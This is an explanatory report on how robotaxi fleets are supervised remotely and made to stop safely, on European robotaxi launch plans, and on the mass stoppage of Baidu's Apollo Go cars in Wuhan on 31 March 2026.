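# European and Polish robotaxi plans after the Wuhan outage of 2026

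## How a robotaxi fleet is driven, supervised and stopped

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers while an automated driving system, made up of sensors, computers and software, drives it. Passengers usually order one through a phone app. Some services keep a safety driver on board who can take over at any time, while others run with only passengers inside. *Learning for deployment of robotaxis at scale* (Skogsmo and Beiker, 2025), a study for the Swedish road research institute VTI, found commercial fleets in the United States and China but no large-scale service in Europe. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis of the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan. By then, companies were preparing services in several European cities, and Poland was about to open its public roads to tests of automated vehicles. How far the outage bears on the European plans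 depends on how much of a robotaxi's work happens inside the car and how much depends on a remote control centre.

### Levels and limits

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, provides the usual terms for dividing the work between person and machine. It sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both while the driver watches the road and corrects its mistakes. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving while it is on.

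At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request if something goes wrong, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds to give that person time. A Level 4 system must handle its own failures within set limits, so nobody needs to step in. A Level 5 system has no such limits and could drive wherever an ordinary driver could.

The operating area of a Level 4 system (in technical texts, the operational design domain) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times for which its makers designed it. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A car can leave its operating area while staying on the roads it was designed for, for instance when heavy snow starts to fall.

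Robotaxi companies generally describe their systems as Level 4. The maker assigns this label. According to SAE International, a system's level reflects what the maker designed it to do, and no set of tests can conclusively establish it. A prototype of a Level 4 system therefore remains Level 4 even with a safety driver at the wheel. The label also does not prove that a car will cope on its own when its connection drops.

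### What the car computes and what it receives

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) divides the work on board into three stages: sense, plan and act. In the sensing stage, software combines data from cameras and other sensors to work out where the car is, what surrounds it and where other road users are heading. The planning stage picks an action, such as waiting or overtaking, then a collision-free path and a speed for each part of it. In the acting stage, controllers turn the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

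All of this has to run inside the car, because a decision such as braking for a child is too urgent to send to remote staff. *Advice, not control* (2026), published by Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, gives the typical one-way delay between a car and its support staff as about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 50 km/h, a car travels between two and three and a half metres in that time, before anyone has reacted.

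Much still comes from outside the car. SAE International lists the fleet functions as sending cars out, authorising each trip and its route, handling emergencies and breakdowns, and answering to the police and other authorities on the car's behalf. Maps and software updates also arrive over the network. The car can store both, so a failed download need not disturb a trip in progress, but a faulty update can reach every car in the fleet. People in the control centre also help when the software gets stuck.

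Skogsmo and Beiker found that every known robotaxi deployment relies on some link to a control centre. Staff use the link to monitor the cars, help in unexpected situations such as unannounced road works, and order a car to make a safe stop. Regulators typically require these abilities. But because the centre can halt any car, a single mistake or breakdown there could affect the whole fleet.

### Advice from a distance, driving from a distance

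Control centres handle two different tasks, remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information, advice or permission while the car still does the driving. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops before an object that looks too big to drive over. An assistant sees through the car's cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. In remote driving, a person outside the car steers and brakes it in real time over a data link.

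From the outside the two can be hard to tell apart. Shi and colleagues propose a test: look at where the operator's input enters the car's own processing. If it enters at the sensing or planning stage, the operator is assisting. If it goes straight to the controllers, the operator is driving. A steering wheel on the operator's desk settles nothing, since the software might read a turn of that wheel merely as a hint that the operator would go round the obstacle. They also mention a kind of intervention that is neither advice nor driving, in which staff release a car to start its trip, order it to stop or switch the system off. (German law gives such work to a role of its own, the technical supervision.)

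Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) likens its assistance to phoning a friend. The car sends a request, a member of staff answers, and the driving software can use or reject the answer. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 such staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and they did not watch the cars continuously. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a specialised team in the United States could move a car that had stopped. *Comparing Robotaxis*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, who rode in both Waymo's and Baidu's cars in early 2025, reports that when a Baidu car needed help, a remote driver in the company's Wuhan centre steered, braked and accelerated it with controls like those of a car.

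Nobody outside the companies can say how often remote staff step in. The office of US senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American operators in February 2026, and all seven declined to answer, according to its *Remote Back Seat Operators*. This is a serious gap because the effect of a control centre failure depends on how often cars need help. A ten-minute failure will catch fewer than one car in a hundred when it needs help if each car needs it about once a day, but most of the fleet if each car needs it every five minutes.

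The companies also assured the senator's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but at least once it did not. American accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information. Remote assistance can therefore change what a car does, even though none of the definitions above counts it as driving.

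### Continue, pull over or stop

If a car loses its data link, or its computers detect a fault in one of its parts, what it should do depends on what still works.

If a car loses only its link to staff, it can keep driving, because its sensors, stored map and planning software are on board. Inside its operating area, it should not need human help. Continuing keeps the road clear and gets the passengers where they are going. But until the link returns, staff cannot answer the car's next request for help, order it to stop or hear a passenger who presses the emergency button. Operators therefore do not let a car drive indefinitely without a link. Several told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars will often pull off to the side of the road if they cannot reach an assistant in time.

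Pulling over is the standard response because it takes the car out of the way of other traffic. It is also the hardest way to stop for a car that may already have a problem. The car's sensors must work well enough for it to change lanes, perhaps across a stream of traffic, and it must find an empty stretch of kerb or hard shoulder, which a city street or a bridge may not have. A car that pulls over can still stop in a bad place. *When Stopping Fails*, a survey of documented incidents by Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), describes several robotaxis in Austin, Texas, that pulled over in severe weather in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

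Stopping in the lane is the simplest manoeuvre for the car, and it removes the danger that a vehicle that cannot see properly runs into something ahead, but the car may then be hit from behind. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated what would happen if a car lost its remote link and braked to a standstill with another vehicle behind it. They used about 186,000 scenes of one vehicle following another, taken from drone recordings of a straight city street, and varied the reaction time of the driver behind from zero to two and a half seconds. When the front car braked firmly, 8% to 9% of the scenes ended in a collision at a reaction time of one second, and 49% to 73% at two seconds, depending on how they modelled the driver behind. When the front car braked half as hard, the range at two seconds was 19% to 35%.

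These figures are shares of simulated scenes, not crash rates. The simulation left out how often links fail and how often somebody is following closely, and many modern cars would brake automatically. It also covered remotely driven cars with no automated system to fall back on, whereas a working Level 4 car could slow more gently or steer aside. The result still applies to robotaxis in one respect, because the driver behind a robotaxi has no more warning of a lost data link than the driver behind a remotely driven car.

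A car stopped in a live lane also blocks traffic, sometimes including emergency vehicles. Tandon and colleagues describe an incident in Austin in 2026 in which a robotaxi reportedly stopped in the roadway near a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance.

The hardest case arises when the link fails while a remote operator is using it. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe a car that reaches a construction site outside its operating area, calls for help and starts to move through with a remote operator's guidance. If the connection then degrades, the operator can no longer control the car, and the car's own system was not designed to drive there, so neither can be relied on to stop it safely. They propose allowing remote help only where a dedicated system on the car could still bring it to an adequate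 stop unaided. That would shrink the area in which remote help is available, although operators particularly want it at construction sites.

### The minimal risk condition

When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, it must reach a stable, stopped state that engineers and lawmakers call the minimal risk condition. The movement that takes it there is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. A Level 4 system must be able to reach this condition by itself.

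Under SAE International's definition, a minimal risk condition can be a stop in the current lane, a manoeuvre out of traffic or even a drive back to the depot. The right form depends on what has failed and on the relative risks of continuing, pulling off and stopping in place. If the driving system fails completely, for example because its computers have lost both main and backup power, a separate mechanism may stop the car wherever it is. SAE does not count that as reaching a minimal risk condition, although the effect on a driver stuck behind the car is the same.

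Smith points out that the model case of a minimal risk condition was always a stop on the shoulder or elsewhere outside the traffic lanes, and calls the concept "rather hopelessly confused". In Smith's view, a car that merely pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably a Level 3 car. SAE's text does not clearly support so strict a reading, since it expressly allows for stopping in the current path. But Smith's worry is sound, because "minimal" is relative to the options open to one car at one moment, and the least risky of these may still be dangerous. A car standing in the fast lane of an expressway could satisfy a rule that asks only for a minimal risk condition in SAE's sense.

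### When one fault stops many cars

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables many vehicles at once because they share a component, such as a server or a mobile network. According to Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, all of a robotaxi company's cars depend on central cloud systems for routing, navigation and remote assistance.

An example with invented numbers shows why averages hide the problem. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that run around the clock, each car fails and stops once per 1,000 hours on average. Faults in the individual car account for 99% of that failure rate, and a shared fault that stops every car accounts for the other 1%.

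| | Faults in single cars | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| How often, across the fleet | 0.99 times per hour | once per 100,000 hours |
| Cars stopped each time | 1 | 1,000 |
| Average number of cars stopped per hour | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The fleet averages one stopped car per hour, the same as it would with no shared fault, and one or two tow trucks could handle that. But about once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, all 1,000 cars stop together. If every fault were independent, even ten cars stopping within the same hour would happen only about once in a thousand years.

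Making individual cars more reliable does little to prevent a mass stop. If their own faults fell by 90%, the average would drop to about one stopped car every nine hours, but a mass stop would still happen once in 11 years. To change that, the operator has to work on what the cars share. It could split the fleet between two independent servers, which would make mass stops twice as frequent but half as large. Or it could build cars that can drive on to a sensible parking place without the server, so a server fault need not strand anyone in traffic.

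Real cases are more complicated than the arithmetic. Tandon and colleagues report that in San Francisco in 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of North Beach and could not clear the road. In December 2025 a power cut in the same city put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars can handle dead traffic lights, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first, and Tech Brew reports that many asked at once while the mobile network was also down. This caused a large traffic jam, even though the individual cars had not broken down. The safety check works well for one car at a time, but it became a bottleneck when many cars needed it at once.

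### Permission to test, to sell and to carry passengers

An operator needs several kinds of official permission, which news reports often fail to distinguish. A test permit allows a company to try out a vehicle on public roads before it has normal approval, usually for a limited period and on conditions such as having a safety driver on board. Type approval certifies that a vehicle model or system meets the technical rules, and in Europe a manufacturer needs it before selling the vehicle or having it registered in the normal way. A passenger transport licence covers who may charge fares and what the operator owes its passengers.

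A company can hold one of these without the others. With only a test permit, it may be able to drive around a city for months without ever selling a ride. Type approval does not authorise a company to run a taxi service either. California's system differs from Europe's, but it also separates these approvals. After the state's motor vehicle department approved Waymo's new vehicle platform and larger territory, the company still had to ask the state's utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

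The control centre fits awkwardly into this scheme because it is neither a vehicle nor a taxi. Skogsmo and Beiker list as an open question whether regulation should cover the whole robotaxi service, not just the vehicles, and if so, in what form.

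## European launch plans and safety warnings up to March 2026

By the end of March 2026, companies had announced robotaxi services or trials in eight places in Europe, and some had promised to start in cities they had not yet named. Most of these projects were still plans or tests. None was in Poland, where an Act of November 2025 was about to allow tests of automated vehicles on public roads.

The table lists the plans as of 31 March. It includes shuttle projects in Berlin and Leuven because they use the same kind of driving system. The entries for Berlin, Leuven and Bolt are less certain than the others because they rely on Mendziņš and Juurikas's *The Electric Robotaxi Revolution is Arriving In Europe in 2026*, an article on a car-charging company's blog.

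| Place | Companies | Promised date | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | Waymo | Pilot in April 2026, public rides from September at the earliest | In tests, but not in the public service |
| London | Uber and Wayve | Trials from spring 2026 | Aim of nobody on board; first stage unclear |
| London | Uber and Baidu | Tests in the first half of 2026 | Yes, at first |
| London | Lyft and Baidu | Tests in 2026 | No announcement |
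| Germany, no city named | Lyft and Baidu | 2026 | Likely in tests |
| Eastern Switzerland | PostBus and Baidu | Regular service by the first quarter of 2027 | Yes, until some point in 2026 |
| Zagreb | Verne, Pony.ai and Uber | "Soon" | No announcement |
| Munich | Uber and Momenta | Tests in 2026 | Yes, at first |
| Hamburg | Mobileye and partners | Driverless service by 2026 | Yes, in the pilot already running |
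| Berlin | MOIA and the transport company BVG | Passenger trials in the first half of 2026 | Yes |
| Leuven | WeRide | Pilot under a test permit | Yes |
| Luxembourg | Stellantis and Pony.ai | Tests, with no date for a public service | No announcement |
| No city named | Bolt and Pony.ai | 2026 | No announcement |

Nine of the thirteen plans relied on driving systems from Chinese companies, four of them on Baidu's. The last column, on safety drivers, matters most for an outage because a safety driver can take the wheel of a stopped car and clear the lane. A control centre failure would therefore do much less harm during tests than in a driverless service. Most of the companies that gave details intended to start with safety drivers and remove them later.

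### London

Britain drew the most companies, largely because its government offered them an early start. In June 2025 the government announced pilots of taxis and "bus-like" services with no driver on board. Fortune (2025) reported that the public could book rides from spring 2026, and that a wider rollout would wait until the Automated Vehicles Act took effect in the second half of 2027. The spring date was a year earlier than the government had first planned.

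In October 2025 Waymo (2025) announced plans to offer Londoners driverless rides in 2026, with Moove helping to run the fleet. It gave more precise dates at an event on 28 January 2026. According to Road Safety GB's *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026), a pilot would begin in April and the public service in September at the earliest. Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026) mentions the last quarter of the year instead.

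Waymo's launch date in London depended largely on the government, which planned to change the regulations in the second half of 2026 to let driverless taxis operate there but had not named a date. Waymo might have had to wait even if it was ready in September.

Waymo also had a lot left to do. In January it had about 24 cars in London, which people were driving to map the streets and collect data. The next stage was to test the automated system with a specialist at the wheel, and Waymo (2026) did not announce the start of those tests until 14 April. It therefore had no cars driving themselves on London's public roads on the evening of the Wuhan outage.

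Wayve, a British start-up, was already testing its system in traffic. In February, Chan (2026) of the Associated Press described one of its Ford Mustangs navigating around jaywalkers and roadworks on a crowded London street. Uber planned to offer rides in Wayve's cars through its app.

### How Baidu came to Europe

Baidu entered Europe through companies that already had customers there. In July 2025 it agreed with Uber to offer Apollo Go cars on Uber's app in markets outside the United States and China (PhocusWire). On 4 August it announced a second agreement, with Uber's American rival Lyft. Baidu and Lyft planned to start in Germany and the United Kingdom in 2026, if regulators approved, and to have thousands of cars across Europe in the following years (Baidu, 2025).

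Baidu would supply the cars, validate the technology and provide technical support, while Lyft would manage operations and sell the rides. The car was the RT6, an electric model that Baidu designed for ride-hailing. Its low price was probably part of the attraction. Mendziņš and Juurikas put it below €30,000, compared with an estimated €100,000 or more for a Jaguar with Waymo's equipment.

Lyft brought local access through FREENOW, a taxi app it had bought that operated in nine European countries and more than 180 cities. FREENOW already had relationships with regulators and taxi operators in Germany and the United Kingdom, the two countries where Lyft wanted to begin.

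Baidu also had a large existing service, with more than 1,000 cars and 11 million completed rides. It cited its coverage of more than 3,000 square kilometres "in Wuhan alone" as evidence that it could grow from tests to full commercial operation. The city where the fleet later stopped was one of the main examples it used in Europe. Baidu also advertised a "10-layer safety redundancy architecture", but it did not list the layers, and backup systems inside a car are little help against a fault shared across the fleet.

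On 22 December 2025 Uber and Lyft announced that they would bring Baidu's cars to London through separate partnerships, according to The Star's *Uber and Lyft plan to bring robotaxis to London* (2025). Uber expected testing to start in the first half of 2026. Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, expected to test "dozens of vehicles" in 2026, pending approval, and to expand to hundreds. Lyft and Baidu had signed a definitive agreement the weekend before the announcement.

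According to AltexSoft's *Robotaxis Hit London*, Uber planned to start with supervised trips and move to driverless ones later. London was Baidu's second large market with left-hand traffic. In a statement quoted by Movemnt, the company said it would build on its tests in Hong Kong, where it had held a permit since late 2024.

Both London plans relied on Baidu, so a fault in its software or servers could have stopped Uber's and Lyft's cars at the same time. The two services might still have competed on price and service quality.

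Baidu's Swiss project was smaller and had a more detailed timetable. Its partner was PostBus, the bus company of the Swiss postal service, which wanted bookable cars for rural areas and off-peak hours where ordinary buses serve people poorly. PostBus' *AmiGo*, named after the service, sets out the steps:

- From December 2025, the first cars would map the roads with safety drivers and no passengers.
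- In the first half of 2026, selected users would ride, still with safety drivers.
- Later in 2026, the first cars would run without safety drivers, provided they met all safety and quality requirements.
- By the first quarter of 2027, regular service would begin, eventually with up to 25 cars.

Each car would seat four, and passengers on similar routes might share one. The tests were to begin around Altstätten in the canton of St Gallen, and PostBus would gradually enlarge the test area as it gained experience. The service might eventually cover about 80 square kilometres and 16 municipalities, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss PostBus tests automated taxis*. Two federal offices and four cantons supported the project. TechNode (2026) reported road tests under way in June.

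The companies did not explain in either the Lyft or the PostBus announcement where the servers and control centre for the European cars would be, or who would staff them. If the European cars depended on the same servers as the cars in Wuhan, a failure in China could strand passengers in St Gallen.

Data rules might have kept Baidu's European and Chinese fleets on separate servers. S&P Global notes that several EU countries restrict foreign access to critical geographic data or its storage abroad, which makes it hard for Chinese companies to operate without local infrastructure. Servers in Europe would protect European cars from a server failure in China, but not from a faulty software update that Baidu sent to both fleets.

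### Zagreb, Germany and the smaller trials

Zagreb was closer to a launch than London, although nobody had given a date. *Verne, Pony.ai, and Uber Partner to Launch Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026) announced the Zagreb service on 26 March, five days before the outage. The Chinese company Pony.ai would supply the driving system. Verne, a Croatian start-up founded by the sports-car maker Mate Rimac and others, would own and run the cars and obtain the approvals. Passengers would book rides through Uber or Verne's own app. The partners were already testing on Zagreb's roads and hoped to have thousands of cars there and elsewhere within a few years.

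There was some reason for doubt. Lider's *Robotaxis Arrive in Europe in 2026*, a Croatian article from the previous autumn, notes that under Rimac's 2021 forecast, Zagreb should have had robotaxis a year earlier. Verne had designed a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, but it was still a prototype. The service would therefore start with the Arcfox Alpha T5, which Pony.ai had developed with the Chinese manufacturer BAIC, according to The Next Web's *Uber, Pony.ai, and Rimac’s Verne announce Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service* (2026). Using a finished car and driving system removed the largest obstacle. The service opened on 8 April, according to Pony.ai's *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026).

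German plans were more cautious, at least at first. In September 2025, Uber and Momenta (2025), another Chinese developer, announced Level 4 tests in Munich for 2026. Engadget's *Uber and partner Momenta will start testing robotaxis in Europe next year* adds that their service would begin with safety drivers. Lider expected German tests in general, including those of Lyft and Baidu, to start the same way.

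A pilot in Hamburg was already carrying passengers in vehicles with a safety driver and technology from the Israeli company Mobileye. S&P Global reported that a fully driverless service should follow by 2026. In Berlin, BVG and Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA planned to run five electric vans with safety operators between about 80 stops in 15 square kilometres of the city's north-west.

At this size, even a complete failure would have been a local nuisance. Five stopped vans can block a few streets, and their safety operators can usually drive them away. Skogsmo and Beiker report that companies running robotaxi fleets dismissed projects such as "15 vehicles in Oslo or 5 in La Rochelle" because they offered too little to learn compared with the fleets in the United States and China. The table omits Oslo because this remark gives a number of vehicles but no launch date.

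### Advice from the American and Chinese fleets

The study by Skogsmo and Beiker was meant to draw lessons from those larger fleets before they reached Europe. Between January and August 2025, the two researchers and their team rode in robotaxis in both countries, held two focus groups in California and interviewed about 40 people, nearly half of them in California. Sweden's innovation agency paid for the study. Pony.ai, which had its own plans for Europe, and the car maker Zeekr, which builds a vehicle for Waymo, also supported it.

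The evidence from China was more limited. The team spoke to manufacturers, researchers and users there but could not interview local officials. It tried Baidu's cars in Beijing, not Wuhan.

Much of the advice is about settling who is in charge before the cars arrive. Californian cities had little say over robotaxis because the state granted the permits. San Francisco's officials complained for months that the cars disrupted traffic and emergency services, and in December 2023 the city sued the state's utilities commission for letting the companies expand. A court rejected the suit in January 2025 and called the incidents "relatively minor". In Arizona, where cities and companies worked together more closely, the rollout caused less trouble. Skogsmo and Beiker therefore advise European cities to decide first what they want robotaxis to achieve, then demand performance data from operators and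 manage the kerbs where passengers get in and out.

Another lesson is to involve the emergency services early. In San Francisco, one robotaxi misread the fire engines around a burning house and pulled over right in front of the house. Developers also learned that police officers needed a way to get into a stuck car and drive it away.

Regulators in California acknowledged to the study team that they had underestimated "immobilizations", in which a car stops in a minimal risk condition but may block traffic. Companies had to report crashes, but a car could block a street without crashing. Skogsmo and Beiker recommend specific reporting rules for such events. They also want regulators to track early signs of trouble, such as unexplained hard braking, instead of waiting for collisions.

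The study's lessons do not cover fleet-wide stoppages, and its examples of stuck cars all concern individual vehicles. Skogsmo and Beiker stress that every fleet relies on a control centre, but they do not examine what happens to the city when that centre fails. They could have drawn on the 2023 group stoppage in San Francisco's North Beach.

Some of the study's economic findings make the omission more serious. Interviewees thought a robotaxi business needs a city of at least 500,000 people and a fleet of at least a few hundred cars. In a European city, a service of that size would have a better chance of paying for itself, but it would also be large enough for a shared fault to block many streets at once. If the recommended reports recorded the time and place of each stop, a regulator could see when several cars had stopped for the same reason.

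### A divided public

European city dwellers were divided over autonomous vehicles. In November 2025 the polling company OpinionWay surveyed 8,418 adults in Berlin, Brussels, Budapest, London, Madrid, Paris, Rome, Sofia and Warsaw for Clean Cities, a network of non-profit organisations that campaigns for public transport, cycling and electric vehicles. Clean Cities' *City dwellers committed to public transport, but ambivalent about robotaxis* (2026) reports that 37% supported the arrival of autonomous vehicles, 35% opposed it and 28% were undecided.

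Support was highest in Sofia, at 48%, and Paris, at 41%. Opposition was highest in London and Madrid, at 38% each. If OpinionWay questioned about the same number of people in each capital, roughly 935, a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so London's opposition would be hard to distinguish from the average of 35%.

Clean Cities published no separate figure for Warsaw, but the rankings imply that support there was no higher than the 41% in Paris, and opposition no higher than the 38% in London and Madrid. At least about a fifth of Warsaw's respondents must therefore have been undecided.

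The differences between groups were larger than those between most of the cities:

| Group | Support for autonomous vehicles |
|---|---|
| Men | 43% |
| Women | 32% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 50% |
| Aged 45 to 64 | 32% |
| Parents of primary school children | 52% |
| Very conservative | 53% |
| Strongly left-wing | 29% |

These numbers need careful reading because the press release describes the question without quoting it. Its headline refers to robotaxis, but its results refer to "autonomous vehicles", which some respondents may have taken to include private self-driving cars. Someone who would like to own such a car might not want a fleet of driverless taxis on their street. The figures for public transport were far less ambiguous, with 83% wanting more and better trams, metros and trains, and 63% supporting turning some car lanes on major roads into bus or tram lanes if that made public transport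 faster and more reliable.

Clean Cities worried chiefly about congestion and competition with public transport. It cited modelling in which robotaxis took from 7% to 80% of the public transport market, depending heavily on regulation, and urged mayors to set rules before the companies arrived. A footnote on congestion also mentions "anecdotal evidence of mysterious hold-ups and even a city-wide shutdown", but Clean Cities did not name the city or base any demand on the shutdown. The idea that a whole fleet might stop was therefore circulating in Europe two months before the Wuhan outage.

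### The warning of 30 March

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels non-profit that campaigns for safer roads, published *Europe’s robotaxi expansion risks lack of safety oversight* (2026) on 30 March, one day before the outage. The ETSC warned that commercial launches were outpacing Europe's ability to investigate accidents, and named Zagreb and London as examples. In Britain, the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles was monitoring Waymo's trial, but the independent Road Safety Investigation Branch that the government had promised was not yet operating.

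ETSC compared this with the United States, where one federal agency collects crash reports and oversees recalls and another investigates accidents independently. Pony.ai, the supplier for Zagreb, had to recall its automated vehicles in 2022 after a collision in California.

A more recent case shows why ETSC wanted independent investigators. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an American school during the morning drop-off. The car was travelling at 17 miles per hour where the limit was 25, but a school zone with a limit of 15 had ended only 12 metres earlier. In regulators' discussions, such collisions had sometimes been treated as unavoidable for the automated car. ETSC disagreed, because European rules require an automated system to anticipate danger, for instance by slowing down beside a queue of cars at a school. An investigator can establish from the car's data whether it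 had done so, but would have found nothing wrong by only checking its speed against the limit.

ETSC called for an EU road safety agency to oversee the rollout and set conditions for any further expansion. It said that experts with no ties to manufacturers should investigate crashes and that operators should have to report all collisions and near misses publicly. It also wanted authorities to monitor the vehicles continuously so that software updates do not introduce new risks.

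A campaign group had made these demands, and no regulator had adopted them as a package. They also addressed a different danger from the one that appeared in Wuhan the next evening. The reporting condition would require an operator to disclose that a robotaxi had hit another car, but not necessarily that a hundred had stopped without hitting anything. The demand to monitor software updates comes closest to addressing what happened in Wuhan, since a faulty update can disable a whole fleet, but it would not apply if a server or mobile network failed.

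## The Wuhan outage and China's licence freeze

Police in Wuhan began to receive calls about stopped robotaxis at 8:57 p.m. on Tuesday 31 March 2026, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars, from Baidu's Apollo Go service, were stuck in the road. Some accounts give 8:57 as the time the cars stopped, but that is when the first call came in, so the fault probably began a little earlier.

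### The evening of 31 March

The cars had stopped on main roads and elevated expressways. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026), citing witnesses and passengers, describes cars in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese news service, reports that several were stopped in the main lanes of the Third Ring Expressway.

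Passengers had very different experiences. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) spoke to one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated part of the Third Ring. The app still showed the trip as under way, and Lu called customer service repeatedly without an answer. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. The trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. Baidu offered Lu a free ride, another free trip and two 20-yuan vouchers.

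Another passenger got out much sooner. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats a Red Star News account in which the car drove jerkily from the start, then turned a corner and stopped. An on-screen message told the passenger to stay inside with the seat belt fastened and said staff would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody came. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault, offered a refund and said the passenger could get out. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal ifeng, says the system cut off a third passenger's SOS calls several times, and customer service answered only after more than 20 calls.

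The passengers whom news reports often describe as trapped could open the car doors, according to a traffic police officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The officer said that some stayed inside and called the police because they were afraid to get out among moving cars. Lu stayed inside for the same reason. Local media put the longest waits at nearly two hours. If that figure comes from Lu, it covers the whole trip, and the car was stopped for less time.

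Other drivers ran into some of the stopped robotaxis. Wang mentions videos of cars being hit from behind, and TechNode reports multiple rear-end collisions, but nobody has published a count. Police said no one was injured, which was partly luck, since cars had stopped in the fast lane of an expressway at night.

Police, transport officials and Apollo Go staff then went from car to car, helped the passengers out and towed the vehicles away. By the early hours of 1 April they had reached all the stranded passengers, and traffic gradually returned to normal.

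### How many cars stopped

The best available figure comes from a traffic officer, who said in a video published by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, that at least 100 cars were affected. The true number may well be higher. The written police statement mentioned numerous cars but gave no total. Internet Info Agency gives "up to 100", which turns the officer's minimum into a maximum. Witnesses cited by TechNode spoke of dozens, but no one at the roadside could see the whole city.

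The size of the Wuhan fleet is even less certain. OECD's *Fatal braking failure sparks safety concerns for China’s Wuhan robotaxi fleet* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives more than 500 cars in August 2024. A summary attached to Caixin's article gives more than 1,000 as of late 2024. Both figures come from summaries written by software and were over a year old on the night of the outage. The higher figure also fits poorly with Baidu's August 2025 statement that its Apollo Go fleet had more than 1,000 cars across all cities.

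If 100 cars stopped, that was between a tenth and a fifth of the Wuhan fleet. The share of cars on the road was larger, since some of the others would have been charging or parked, but the known figures do not show that every car in service stopped. If a server that every car needs constantly had failed, all the cars in service should have stopped. A partial stoppage would suggest a fault in a server or mobile network covering part of the city, or in a service that cars need only occasionally.

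### An undisclosed cause

The morning after the outage, police attributed it to a "system failure", but called this a preliminary judgement and said the investigation was continuing. On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau told reporters that the authorities would publish the findings and corrective measures, according to FintecDaily. As of 24 July, the government had not published a cause, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star. In early September, FintecDaily found that Baidu had still not disclosed what triggered the fault or what it had changed.

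Every explanation more specific than "system failure" comes from Baidu's customer service or from outsiders. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the control centre was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. TechNode's analysts also suspected the cloud connection but did not rule out a flaw in the software. By August, 凤凰网科技 was calling the event a cloud system failure without qualification, although no new evidence had appeared.

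A lost connection to the control centre is still a reasonable guess. The screens and hazard lights worked, so the cars had power. Lu's car left the carriageway once the SOS system responded, which suggests a working car waiting for contact with the control centre more than a crash of the driving software. But Lu's was one of at least a hundred cars, and it is unclear whether it drove itself or a remote operator drove it. The SOS calls may have failed because they ran over the same broken link, or because too many passengers called at once.

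A lost connection would also not fully explain why the cars stopped where they were. Inside its operating area, a Level 4 car that loses its link should be able to drive on for a while or pull over. Zhu told Wang that the cars should ideally have moved to the roadside instead of stopping in active lanes. Unless the fault disabled the driving system itself, stopping there was a design decision that Baidu could have made differently.

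An industry insider told The Paper, in remarks that FintecDaily repeats, that the cars had probably run a safety self-check and stopped deliberately as a precaution. But 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*, a column in a Korean technology newspaper, cites the Chinese outlet 36Kr's argument that a safe stop can be the right response for one car and still endanger a city's traffic when dozens of cars stop together.

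Apollo Go had smaller failures before the 2026 outage. According to FintecDaily, several of its cars stalled on Wuhan's streets in July 2024 and caused a traffic jam, and a map fault interrupted the service in August 2024. The cars share maps just as they share servers, so a fault in either can affect many of them at once.

### What Baidu told investors and passengers

Baidu did not answer requests for comment after the outage. Its chief executive, Robin Li, came closest to the subject on 18 May, when the company presented its first-quarter results. In Benzinga's *Full Transcript* (2026), Li tells investors that Apollo Go's safety record remained "industry leading" and mentions "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale", which the company handled "with rigor". He did not name Wuhan in that passage. The only analyst who asked about robotaxis asked about business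 abroad. Li and the finance chief both cited Baidu's largest robotaxi city as a success because the service there had broken even on each car, although Baidu's cars in that city were off the road at the time.

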